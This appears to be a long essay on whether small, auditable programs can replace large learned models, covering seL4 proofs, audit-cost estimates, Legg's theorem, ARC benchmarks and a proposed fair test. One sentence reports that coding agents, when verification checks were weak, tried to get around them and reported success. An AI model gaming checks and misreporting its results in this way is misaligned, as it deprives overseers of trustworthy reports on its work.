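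People may also review code differently when they believe a model wrote it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* showed developers human-written code and told them that a language model had written some of it. They spent more time on the code attributed to the model but did not examine it more closely. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of people who review AI-written changes, calls for controlled studies of fatigue and excessive trust in AI.

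When a model reports a bug in a program, a person can confirm it by looking at the line in question. When the model reports no bugs, the person has nothing to confirm and has to rely on the model's learned weights. Confidence in a program that runs without learned weights may therefore still depend on weights that nobody can read.

### seL4 and machine-checked proof

An alternative is to prove that the code is correct and let a small program check the proof, as mathematicians do with Lean. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which controls other programs' access to memory and hardware. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code when its developers completed the first proof in 2009, and the proof covered 7,500 lines of the C.

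The proof was 200,000 lines long, about 27 for every line of code it verified, and would make a stack of paper half a metre high if printed. The whole project, including new research and tools, took about 25 person-years, or six hours per verified line at 1,800 hours a year. The developers thought they could do it again in less than ten person-years.

Before seL4's developers began verifying its C code in earnest, testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in it. Verification found another 144, about one for every 50 lines. In more than 15 years of use since then, the developers have learned of no case in which the verified code departed from its specification, though they have found small defects in the parts that the proof doesn't cover.

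seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists those parts. The proof assumes that the hardware works, that the assembly code is correct, and that about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the system in the right state. It also assumes that no attached device overwrites the system's memory. The proof that secrets don't leak ignores timing, although a program can sometimes infer a secret from how long an operation takes. A person still has to review these assumptions, and also has to decide whether the specification describes what users want.

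AI can now do much of the work of proving software correct. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that combines language models with conventional proof tools and proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in a test set taken from seL4. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), coding agents wrote security software and had a prover check 49,280 conditions. Supervising the agents cost roughly a twentieth to a fortieth as much as comparable verification by hand.

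For most of this software, the prover showed only that certain run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, could not occur. Only selected parts had full proofs that the code did its job. Some other defects appeared only in tests or when people read the specifications. When the checks were weak, the agent tried to get around them and reported success.

### Hours for 500, 5,000 and 50,000 lines

These figures allow a rough estimate of what an audit by reading would take. Suppose that:

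- a reader covers 200 lines an hour;
- the code has one fault per 50 lines, as in seL4 before verification;
- each of five readers independently catches half of the faults;
- the program consists of 500-line parts, and checking whether two parts interfere takes 15 minutes.

A 5,000-line program has ten parts and 45 pairs of parts. A 50,000-line program has 100 parts and 4,950 pairs.

| Lines | One reading | Five readings | Checking pairs of parts | Total hours | Faults left after five readings |
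|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.5 hours | 12.5 hours | none | 13 | 0.3 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 25 hours | 125 hours | 11 hours | 136 | 3 of 100 |
| 50,000 | 250 hours | 1,250 hours | 1,238 hours | 2,488 | 31 of 1,000 |

Five people could audit a 500-line program in an afternoon, and many of the programs that coding agents wrote for games are shorter than that. Auditing 5,000 lines would take about 17 working days in total, which might be worthwhile for a proof checker or a medical device. Auditing 50,000 lines would take one person well over a year and still miss dozens of faults. AutoAscend has many thousands of lines and probably falls between the last two rows of the table, while Cyc is far larger than any program size listed there.

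The last column is optimistic because it assumes that readers miss different faults, and hidden faults would make it even more optimistic. Tangled or unfamiliar code might take twice as long to read. The estimate also covers only one version of the program. If a coding agent rewrote a tenth of a 5,000-line program every week, reading just the new code five times would take another 12.5 hours a week.

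## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table lists the main cases so far. "Search" here means trying out possible actions or solutions before choosing one.

| Case | Who wrote the core | Approximate size | What it received | Search at run time | Strongest learned rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Researchers, from specialists | Almost 500 rules | A doctor's answers | None beyond chaining rules | None tested | Level with the best specialists on ten cases |
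| XCON | McDermott and DEC staff | 250 rules, later 10,129 | Orders and component data | Almost none | None tested | 95–98% accuracy |
| DXplain | Hospital staff | Hundreds of thousands of entries | Findings that people had coded | None | GPT-4 | 26 against 23 of 36 cases |
| Cyc | Lenat's team | 30 million assertions | Logical statements | Chaining assertions | None tested | No evidence of general intelligence |
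| Text compression (durilca) | People | 13 GB of counts while running | Raw text | None | tufazip | File 21% larger |
| Photographs | People, with learned weights on top | Not comparable | Pixels | None | AlexNet | 26.2% errors against 15.3% |
| Stockfish's old evaluation | Developers, with automatic tuning | A quarter of the engine's code | Exact position and rules | Millions of positions | NNUE | 93 Elo points behind, later about 250 |
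| ACAS Xu table | An algorithm, from a hand-written model | Over 2 GB | Seven quantities | None | Networks trained to copy it | Networks close but not exact |
| HAGeo | Researchers | Dozens of rules, plus heuristics | A formal problem | Up to 4,096 attempts | AlphaGeometry2 | 28 against 30 of 30 |
| AutoAscend | A contest team | Many thousands of lines | A text screen | Little | RAPH, partly hand-written | Nearly three times the median score |
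| Atari programs | Codex | Varies by game | The screen | Little | PPO | Median of 0.81 against 0.92 |
| Ant | Codex | A short gait, plus a simulator | Joint readings and the simulator | 384 simulated steps per move | Common reinforcement-learning results | About level |
| Fluid control | Coding agents | A few lines upwards | Sensor readings | None | Best of three trained methods | 8 wins, 2 ties, 3 losses |
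| Shared benchmarks | Codex | 20 to 200 lines for battles | The networks' observations | Some route planning | Best network on each task | Behind on 4 of 16 tasks |
| Unfamiliar partners | Coding agents | 133 to 316 lines on average | Rules in words | Little | Trained networks | Ahead in two games, mixed in Hanabi |
| Lean proof checkers | People, and Claude | 6,000 to 8,000 lines | A complete proof | None | None, since they only check | Check proofs of millions of lines |

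These cases are not a random sample, because researchers are more likely to publish a small program that does well than one that fails. The systems they were compared with also date from different years. GPT-6 Astra has since won NetHack, which AutoAscend never came close to doing. The table is therefore better for finding exceptions to an explanation than for confirming one.

### Four explanations

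Perhaps small programs do well when their input consists of readable, named quantities, such as an enemy's distance. The failure on photographs fits this. Chess and text compression don't fit well, because their inputs are exact symbols and learned weights still improved the results. The Atari programs are another exception, because they did better from the screen than from the console's memory, which holds exact numbers but no labels. Codex's Doom program also had no map or object coordinates, according to *Jiayi Weng* (2026), a summary of Weng's post.

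Another possibility is that the rules are known. A program can then search, as in chess, or an algorithm can compute a table in advance, as for ACAS X. Zhang and colleagues found good evidence for this when they removed the intermediate rewards from the StarCraft battles, so that only the final outcome counted. QMIX then won no battles. Codex could read the rules, and its programs still won every battle on three of the four maps, though their win rate in the Marine battle fell from 85% to 56%. In BabyAI, a set of tasks with written instructions, Codex read the source code but saw no recordings and never ran the environment. Its programs succeeded every time on all six tasks, while the best network averaged 65% after training on 2,000 recordings per task.

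But Codex also beat the model-free networks on 15 of 16 tasks without access to the source code. In the walking task, access may have mainly improved consistency, since the standard deviation across three sessions was 79 points without the code and 8 with it. In NetHack, AutoAscend's programmers copied formulas from the game's public source code, yet their bot stayed near the top of the dungeon.

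A third explanation is that a program's author can find and fix its failures. When the robot fell over running Codex's first walking program, Codex observed that its body was getting ahead of its supporting foot. Codex lowered a speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22 in two rules, and the robot then stayed upright for a full 1,600-step run. Chirra and colleagues found that revising programs after test games raised the average cross-play score in all 30 model-environment combinations they tried.

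Yet GPT-6 Astra often didn't need this feedback. When it had to write each program in a single reply, without running anything, its programs still beat the best trained networks in nine of ten environments. Some failures are also hard to trace to a particular line. Codex wrote hopping programs from the same recordings in two sessions, and one scored 46 and the other 13. Codex had chosen different movements to copy each time, and a reader can't find one faulty line among 24,000 or 48,000 stored examples.

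The last explanation is that the task needs little knowledge. This fits both the 20-line battle program and the trouble with photographs and common sense. XCON, DXplain and AutoAscend are exceptions, because they were useful despite being large. Length is also a poor measure of knowledge, since GPT-6 Astra's coordination programs were much shorter than Claude Opus 5's but generally scored higher. Chirra and colleagues also counted the decisions in each program, including choices between calculated values. Astra's programs averaged 135 decisions and Opus 5's averaged 96.

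The explanation also risks being circular, since nobody knows how much knowledge a task needs until someone has written a program for it. A working 20-line program shows that 20 lines are enough, but when attempts to write a small program fail, one may still exist.

A combination fits the table better than any of the four alone. Small programs tend to do well when the task needs little knowledge beyond what the program can read from its situation. If the rules are known, search can supply some of the missing knowledge. Being able to locate failures mostly affects how quickly someone can write the program.

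### A proof that general predictors must be complex

For one very broad task, there is a proof that no small program is enough. Shane Legg's 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* examines programs that predict sequences of 0s and 1s. It defines a sequence's complexity as the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor reads the sequence so far and guesses the next bit. It has learned the sequence if, after some point, it never guesses wrong again. The predictor may use unlimited time, memory and data.

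He proved that if a predictor p can learn every sequence of complexity n or less, then

complexity of p > n − c

where c is a fixed number that doesn't depend on n or p. In other words, a predictor that can learn everything up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself.

The proof builds a sequence that always contradicts the predictor. Take a predictor that guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie. To build the sequence, ask for its guess, write down the opposite, and repeat:

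| Bits so far | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

Choosing each bit to be the opposite of the predictor's guess produces 101010…, a pattern a child could continue, but the predictor gets every bit wrong. One could add a rule that predicts continued alternation whenever there are two or more bits so far and they have strictly alternated. The same procedure then produces 1001101010…, and the improved predictor gets every bit of that wrong too.

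This procedure produces a contrary sequence for any predictor p. The program that writes the sequence consists of p and a short instruction to reverse each guess, so the sequence's complexity is at most the complexity of p plus a constant c. If p can learn every sequence of complexity n or less, the contrary sequence must have complexity greater than n, because p can't learn it. The complexity of p must therefore be greater than n − c. Guessing at random doesn't help much, because the procedure can always choose the bit that the predictor considers less likely.

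Legg also showed that some powerful predictors are only slightly more complex than this minimum, but that beyond some value of n, nobody can prove that any particular program is one of them. Suppose such proofs existed for every n. A short program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that certifies a predictor for complexity n, and print that predictor. Apart from a fixed part, this program needs only the number n, and writing down n = 1,000,000 takes about 20 bits. It would therefore be a very short description of a predictor that, by the earlier theorem, must have a complexity of about a million bits. This contradicts the theorem, so no such proof can exist for that n. Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1,000 for any reasonable set of axioms.

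### Why the theorem doesn't settle any single task

The theorem is about predictors that can learn every sequence up to some complexity, but a useful task involves only some of those sequences. A short program that always guesses 0 can learn any sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, however complex its beginning. Another short program can learn any repeating pattern, however long.

Legg also proved that one fixed, simple predictor can learn every sequence whose nth bit, beyond some point, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. For the hundredth bit, that limit is about 10³⁰ steps. The sequences that require complex predictors are therefore practically impossible to generate, unlike data from a game or simulator. The predictor is useless in practice because it tests every program of up to n bits before guessing. The obstacle for real tasks is more likely to be limited time and data, which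 are outside the theorem's scope.

The theorem applies equally to neural networks. A short training program that starts with random weights is a simple predictor in Legg's sense, even if it ends up with billions of weights, because those weights come from the data. The theorem also doesn't rule out a powerful program that people can read. A program of 5,000 lines, at 40 characters a line, is 1.6 million bits long, far more than the roughly 1,000 bits at which proofs stop being possible.

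### The bitter lesson and its critics

The practical case against hand-written programs comes from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that built-in human knowledge helps at first but then stops producing gains, and that methods that use ever cheaper computing power eventually overtake programs that rely on it. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, for example, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In *A Better Lesson*, a reply published about a week later, Brooks grants that many of Sutton's examples are good.

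One response is that search doesn't require learned weights. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computing power. His first example is the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 through massive search, with little help from learning. His argument is therefore against building in knowledge, and it may support using a short program that searches. HAGeo and the Ant program both rely on search.

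Critics also point out that hand-written structure survives inside successful hybrids. Stockfish still searches a tree of legal moves, and Sutton acknowledges that image-recognition networks keep a few built-in assumptions. But Stockfish's developers deleted its hand-written knowledge of chess positions, even though Next Chess Move calls that knowledge "probably the best of its class". Sutton would expect them to drop the knowledge and keep the search. Yann LeCun, another sceptic, has said that neurosymbolic approaches are "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn, according to Scientific American.

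The newest response is that learned systems now write the rules. Sutton wants agents that discover things for themselves, "not which contain what we have discovered". A program written by Codex contains explicit rules, but Codex worked out many of them through experiments. In Zhang and colleagues' online tasks with source code, model charges for this averaged $1 to $26 per task. In 2025, Sutton objected to "a symbolic, more manually crafted element". Code written by an agent is symbolic but not manually crafted, so it's unclear whether his objection applies.

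If Sutton is right, readable programs should lead when data and computing power are scarce and fall behind as both grow, and the hand-written parts of hybrids should shrink. The Atari programs fit the first prediction, leading after a million steps and trailing after ten million. If his critics are right, readable parts should last wherever exact rules matter, as in proof checking, and stronger language models should write better programs without people adding more knowledge. Chirra and colleagues found that stronger models did write better programs within the same two hours. Where a program already succeeds every time, as in the MiniGrid tasks, a network can at best match it.

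### Where the learned part sits

Most of the cases involve learned weights somewhere, and what an audit can establish depends on what those weights do.

In AlphaGeometry the network proposes points, while in AI-written Lean proofs it proposes the whole proof. In both cases, auditing the readable part guards against false proofs but doesn't guarantee that the system will find a proof. The assurance is weaker if the readable part checks only whether a move is legal. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, so Google's AlphaGo uses a network to pick out promising moves for its search. An auditor could confirm that AlphaGo never plays an illegal move, but the search may never consider a good move that the network fails to pick out.

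When the network handles perception, as in Jiayuan Mao's system or the robot scripts, an audit can show that the program's conclusions follow from the facts it receives, but not that those facts are true. Translating language into symbols creates the same problem. In 2023 Gary Marcus and Doug Lenat asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date into Cyc's language. The result looked right at first, but it represented the date as touching the object, and even a perfect inference engine would have reasoned from that error.

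Gao and colleagues propose that robot programs should state the conditions for success and check them against images, depth measurements and other sensor readings, instead of accepting a model's output as proof that the task is done. An auditor could read those conditions, although a program may still need a network to interpret the images.

In Stockfish, the network scores positions. An auditor can verify that the engine makes only legal moves and compares the scores correctly, but can learn little about whether the chosen move is good, because that depends on the scores. The exception is when the search reaches checkmate, because the rules alone then determine the result.

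An audit can cover the most when a model writes the program but takes no part in running it, because everything that runs or is used, including libraries and stored data, can be read. But in the PAL method, a language model writes a new Python program for each question, so nobody can audit the program before the question arrives. In the Hanabi hybrids, by contrast, a readable program guides the training of a network, and the network plays the game.

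## What would count as a fair test

None of the experiments so far measured performance, range and ease of audit together in the same program. A fair test would measure all three and avoid the mistakes that make many of the existing comparisons hard to interpret.

### Rules for the comparison

Builders can fit a program to a test without meaning to. McDermott repaired XCON after every ten test orders, and HAGeo's designers chose their heuristics when all 30 geometry problems were public. If a language model writes the program, its training data may include tasks very similar to those in the test, so keeping the test secret is not enough. Freezing the core before writing the test tasks is safer. The builder can publish a hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone edits them, to prove that the core stayed the same.

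Every byte of code, tables and fitted constants should count towards a size limit, as in the Hutter Prize. Otherwise a short program could depend on megabytes of stored examples. One of Codex's hopping programs, for instance, contains 48,000 examples, which take up about 2.7 megabytes at four bytes per number. The data a program stores while it runs needs a separate limit, because otherwise a few lines of code could train a large network during the test.

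The program and the learned model should get the same observations, documents and computing time. Access to the source code can raise a score a lot, as it did in the kitchen tasks, so both or neither should have it. If the program may look ahead in a simulator, the learned model should have access to the simulator too.

Researchers should report who or what wrote the core, how long it took and what it cost. A coding agent brings knowledge from its training data, such as the Hanabi conventions that several models could describe from memory. If its program beats a network that started with random weights, that knowledge may explain the win better than any advantage of code over weights. A good control is to have the same agent build and train a network for the same tasks on the same budget, so that the program and the network both benefit from the same prior knowledge.

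Suppose a core attempts 40 of 100 tasks and gets 38 right. A fair report would give its 95% accuracy on the tasks it attempted, but also its 40% coverage and the total of 38 tasks solved.

Beating a weak rival, like the trained networks in rock-paper-scissors, proves little. A core should be compared with the strongest available model, since people could use that instead, and with a network whose file is no bigger than the core's. If the core loses to the first but beats the second, the cause may be its small size rather than its being written as code.

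Finally, someone has to check that people can audit the core. Independent auditors should search it for planted faults within a fixed number of hours. Some faults should be ones ordinary tests would miss, like the bug Yee and Wagner hid in their voting program.

### ARC and the search that won in 2020

The ARC benchmarks follow more of these rules than most benchmarks do. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in 2019 to test how well a system can learn something new from a few examples. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the format of the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours.

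Here is an invented puzzle of this kind, with numbers for colours:

```
             before       after
example 1    2 0 0 0      2 0 0 2
             2 2 0 0      2 2 2 2
             0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0

example 2    0 3 0 0      0 3 3 0
             0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0
             3 0 0 0      3 0 0 3

test         0 4 0 0      ?
             4 4 0 0
             4 0 0 0
```

The right half becomes a mirror image of the left, so the rows of the answer are 0 4 4 0, 4 4 4 4 and 4 0 0 4. Every ARC puzzle has a different rule, but the rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as symmetry, counting and movement.

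The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winning program searched through combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. For the puzzle above, such a program might try operations such as rotating, recolouring or flipping the grid, and keep any combination that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. Laying a left-to-right mirror image over the original works on both examples, but an upside-down copy fails on example 1, where the bottom row should stay empty.

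Programs of this kind remained the dominant approach for three years. Their weakness is that the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of steps. With 50 operations, there are 125,000 sequences of three steps but 15.6 billion sequences of six. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, left out the puzzles that brute force could solve, and its puzzles usually combine two or more rules.

### Learned, tiny and network-free solvers

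Learned systems took the lead in 2024, when one solved 53.5% of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It used test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on each puzzle's examples before the network answers. The 2025 winner, NVARC, scored 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 with a model of 4 billion weights. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen had the highest score, 91.25%.

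Among commercial models, ARC Prize's *Results* gives GPT-6.2 Astra 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

Much smaller networks can do surprisingly well on the older puzzles. ARC Prize gave its top 2025 paper award to the Tiny Recursive Model, which has about 7 million weights and improves its answer over repeated passes. CompressARC, another prize-winner, trains a small network on a single puzzle with no other data. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that learned from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card.

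AlexNot, which uses no neural network, is the most informative recent entry for this question. Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that it looks for the short program that best accounts for a puzzle's examples. It mutates and recombines candidate programs, using hand-written pattern detectors to guide which changes it tries. A person can read all of its reasoning. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of an ordinary processor's time per puzzle.

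At the other extreme, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system whose agents use a model with 176 billion weights to write and test a program for each puzzle.

| System | Learned weights used while solving | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 winner | None | About 20% | – |
| AlexNot | None | – | 13.3% |
| CompressARC | A small network for each puzzle | 20–34% | 4% |
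| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's transformer | A small network | 44% | 7% |
| A network trained from scratch for the 2026 contest | 76 million | – | 35.7% |
| NVARC | 4 billion | – | 24.0% |
| AlexNot and NVARC together | 4 billion | – | 31.5% |
| Frieder's agents | 176 billion | – | 87.2% |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, some public and some hidden, so small differences mean little. AlexNot's 13.3% is 16 puzzles out of 120, and its lead over the Tiny Recursive Model could be chance. AlexNot's designers could also have read the public puzzles. Still, AlexNot shows that a program without a network can solve some puzzles that combine several rules, and it may have added several points to NVARC's score. But 13% is far below scores of over 90%. Claude models also helped with AlexNot's code, so learned weights played a part in building it.

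ARC also offers evidence that an author's prior knowledge can affect a test. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3, the model's written reasoning used the benchmark's numbers for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor this numbering. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that Gemini's training data probably included a lot of ARC material. A coding agent with similar training could write a better puzzle solver than a programmer who had never seen ARC, and an auditor could not tell from the code which ideas came from old puzzles. ARC Prize now recommends that hidden tasks differ in kind from anything public.

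### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours and is given no instructions or goal. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a game in which the player must discover that a certain object changes the shape of a key, and that the right shape opens the exit. The second level adds pellets that restore the player's limited supply of moves, the third requires the key to be the right colour too, and the last shows only part of the board.

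The score compares the number of actions a player takes with the number people needed on their first try. According to *Explore Before You Solve* (2026), a player who takes twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit. By the same formula, ten times as many would earn 1%.

Rudakov and colleagues wrote a player without learned weights for the six preview games of 2025. It divides the screen into single-colour patches and ranks them by how much they look like buttons. It also keeps a map of every screen it has seen and where each action led. At each step it does the following:

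```
if this screen has an untested action of high enough rank:
    try one at random
otherwise, if a known route leads to a screen that has one:
    follow the shortest route
otherwise:
    allow lower-ranked actions and start again
```

With 4,000 actions per game, this player finished ten levels across the three private games. Random play finished six, and a system in which GPT-4.1 wrote code finished five. With eight hours to play, it finished a median of 30 of the 52 levels across all six games. It placed third in the contest despite a bug that sometimes trapped it in a loop.

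That contest counted finished levels and used the number of actions only to break ties. Under the 2026 scoring, a player that tries nearly everything would get very little credit. All three winners of ARC Prize's June 2026 prize for ARC-AGI-3 ran language models. The top team, Tufa Labs, found that its model did worse with hand-made tools, and the third-placed entry did best with most of its extra machinery switched off. In December, Tufa Labs won the full contest with 72.56%.

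Many of the strongest systems write readable programs as they play. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against earlier play, and plan with it. They reran low-scoring games with another model or setting and kept the better result, which raises the average. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a similar agent that scored 99.0% on the public games for $400.

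The 25 public games are a weak test, since *Explore Before You Solve* classifies all of them as solvable without intelligent exploration. In all these systems, a language model writes a new program for each game after the game has started, so nobody can audit the program in advance.

The foundation's method for keeping its games distinct also makes ARC-AGI-3 hard for a small core. Its designers check whether one program could solve two games in at most half the length of two separate solutions. If so, the games are probably too similar, and the check removes such pairs. A small core therefore could not rely on a few tricks that work in many games and would need a general way of discovering rules.

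Test settings can affect scores as much as the choice of model does. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on hidden games when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning. With notes only, Claude Fable 5.2 currently leads with 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% when it can keep its reasoning. Comparing a program that remembers everything with a model limited to its notes would therefore be unfair to the model.

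### How existing benchmarks measure up

| Benchmark | Are the test tasks new to the builder? | Do both sides get the same information? | Does size count? | What it most needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetHack | New dungeons, but public rules | Not quite, since programs handle its text menus more easily | No | A score that rewards progress |
| Atari | No, the games are famous | Yes, if both use the screen | No | New games and randomly repeated actions |
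| Text games | New boards, but mostly familiar rules | Yes | No | Invented rules |
| Offline control data | No, the recordings are public | Only if all or none can read the source code | No | New robots and a limit on stored examples |
| Diagnostic cases | Yes, if nobody has published them | Often not, since people prepare the findings for expert systems | No | Hundreds of cases in one format |
| Text compression | No, the text dates from 2006 | Yes | Yes, except for weights learned while running | Text written after the freeze |
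| ARC-AGI-2 | Hidden, but written before the entries | Yes | No | Harder puzzles and a size limit |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Hidden, but written before the entries | Only with equal memory settings | No | More games and a size limit |

None of these benchmarks includes an audit. The ARC contests come closest to a fair test because they hide their tasks and run every entry offline on the same hardware. Unpublished diagnostic cases would require a lot of factual knowledge, which ARC deliberately avoids testing.

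### A complete test

Suppose the organisers want to know whether one core of at most 200,000 bytes, or about 5,000 lines, can do the work of a large model. They choose four kinds of task:

- 100 grid puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2
- 100 one-level games without instructions, like those in ARC-AGI-3
- 100 text games with invented, written rules
- 100 unpublished diagnostic cases, which every entry receives both as text and as a coded list of findings

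The results would also show whether small programs do better on tasks that need little outside knowledge, such as puzzles and games, than on tasks that need a great deal, such as diagnosis.

Builders get six months, a description of the formats and 20 sample tasks of each kind. After they submit their programs, new writers who have not seen the entries create the puzzles and games, and volunteers confirm that people can solve each one. Doctors who had no part in building the entries select the diagnostic cases.

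| Entry | Built by | Runs during the test |
|---|---|---|
| People's core | Programmers without AI help | Up to 200,000 bytes of code and data |
| Agent's core | A coding agent | The same |
| Small network | The same agent, on the same budget | Up to 200,000 bytes of code and weights |
| Large model | Any laboratory | The strongest model that fits on the test machine |

All four run offline on the same machine, with ten minutes per task and the same limit on stored notes. At one byte per weight, the small network could have just under 200,000 weights, so the Tiny Recursive Model would be about 35 times too large. For reference, the organisers also run the best commercial model on its own hardware and report what the run cost.

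A puzzle counts as solved if one of two answers is exactly right. A game counts if the player finishes it in at most three times as many actions as a typical person. A diagnostic case counts if the correct disease is among the first five listed. An entry can decline a task, which lowers its coverage and counts as a failure.

The number of tasks depends on the smallest difference the organisers want to detect. To distinguish success rates p₁ and p₂, each entry needs about

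n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

tasks. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 60% against 50%, this is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 384. A slightly more careful formula gives 388, so about 390 tasks are needed and 400 leaves a small margin. About the same number would show that an entry is less than 10 points behind another, if both really solve around 55%. Because all entries attempt the same tasks, fewer may be enough. If two entries get different results on only 30% of the tasks, about 235 would do.

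The 390 tasks must be independent. Ten levels of one game are not ten independent trials, because a player who misunderstands the first level will probably fail the others. If results within a game have a correlation of 0.3, then 39 games with ten levels each provide only as much information as 390/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 105, independent tasks. With 100 tasks of each kind, the test would reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more within a kind.

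For the audit, a separate team plants 20 faults in a copy of each core, half of them designed so that the core still passes the sample tasks. Five auditors then spend 30 hours each on a core. The total of 150 hours is close to the 136 estimated earlier for a program of this length. They may run the program but may not use a language model, since the audit would then depend on learned weights. Afterwards they read 50 new situations and write down what the core will do in each.

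The agent's core against the large model is the main comparison. A core passes if:

1. It solves at least half of the tasks. Otherwise two entries that both failed nearly everything would count as equal.
2. The 95% confidence interval rules out its being 10 or more points behind the large model.
3. It attempts at least 80% of the tasks of every kind.
4. The auditors together find at least 18 of the 20 planted faults and, on average, correctly predict at least 45 of the 50 actions.

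A team that normally catches only 70% of such faults would find 18 or more by luck about 4% of the time. These pass marks are judgements, and someone testing a medical device might set them much higher, but it is important to set them before the test.

### What each result would mean

The best result for the small core would be a pass for the people's core, because no learned weights would have been used at any stage. A pass for the agent's core would show that a readable program can replace a large model at run time. The case would be stronger if that core also beat the small network, since the same agent built both under the same byte limit. If the two tied, the code would perform no better than the network, but people could still read it.

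If both cores fell well behind the large model, that would count against the small core. Running further versions with limits of 2 and 20 megabytes would help explain why. If the scores rose steadily with the limit, the cores probably lacked knowledge, and a core large enough to compete might be too large to audit. Good scores on puzzles and games but poor ones on diagnosis would also suggest that they lacked knowledge. If a core matched the large model but failed the audit, it would be a small program that works but can't be audited by hand.

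Other results would mainly show that learned models write good programs. Suppose the core written by the agent passes, the one written by people solves only a fifth of the tasks, and each new model writes a better core than the last. The core would then run without learned weights, but writing it would apparently require them. Systems that write a new program for every task, like the leading ones on ARC-AGI-3, show even less about a core because they need the language model during the test.

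### The limits of any finite test

A table of answers could pass any fixed test and be useless for everything else, so a sceptic might object that no finite benchmark can demonstrate general competence. Freezing the core before anyone writes the tasks rules this out, but the result would still tell us little about other kinds of tasks, or about tasks from other people. If a core solved 240 of the 400 tasks, we could expect it to solve between 55% and 65% of further tasks from the same writers and doctors. Even with a perfect score, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.75%, which would be far too high for collision avoidance.

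A model can score well on one ARC benchmark and poorly on another. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026 but at 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of that drop came from the memory settings, but treating the first score as a measure of general reasoning would still have led to a very wrong prediction of the second.

The objection applies equally to neural networks, so it is no reason to prefer them to a small core. Legg's theorem also rules out a small program that can learn every sequence, so a claim of competence has to be about a stated range of tasks. A finite test can support such a claim and can refute a broader one. The organisers could probe the range further by keeping the same frozen core and asking different people to add a new kind of task each year.
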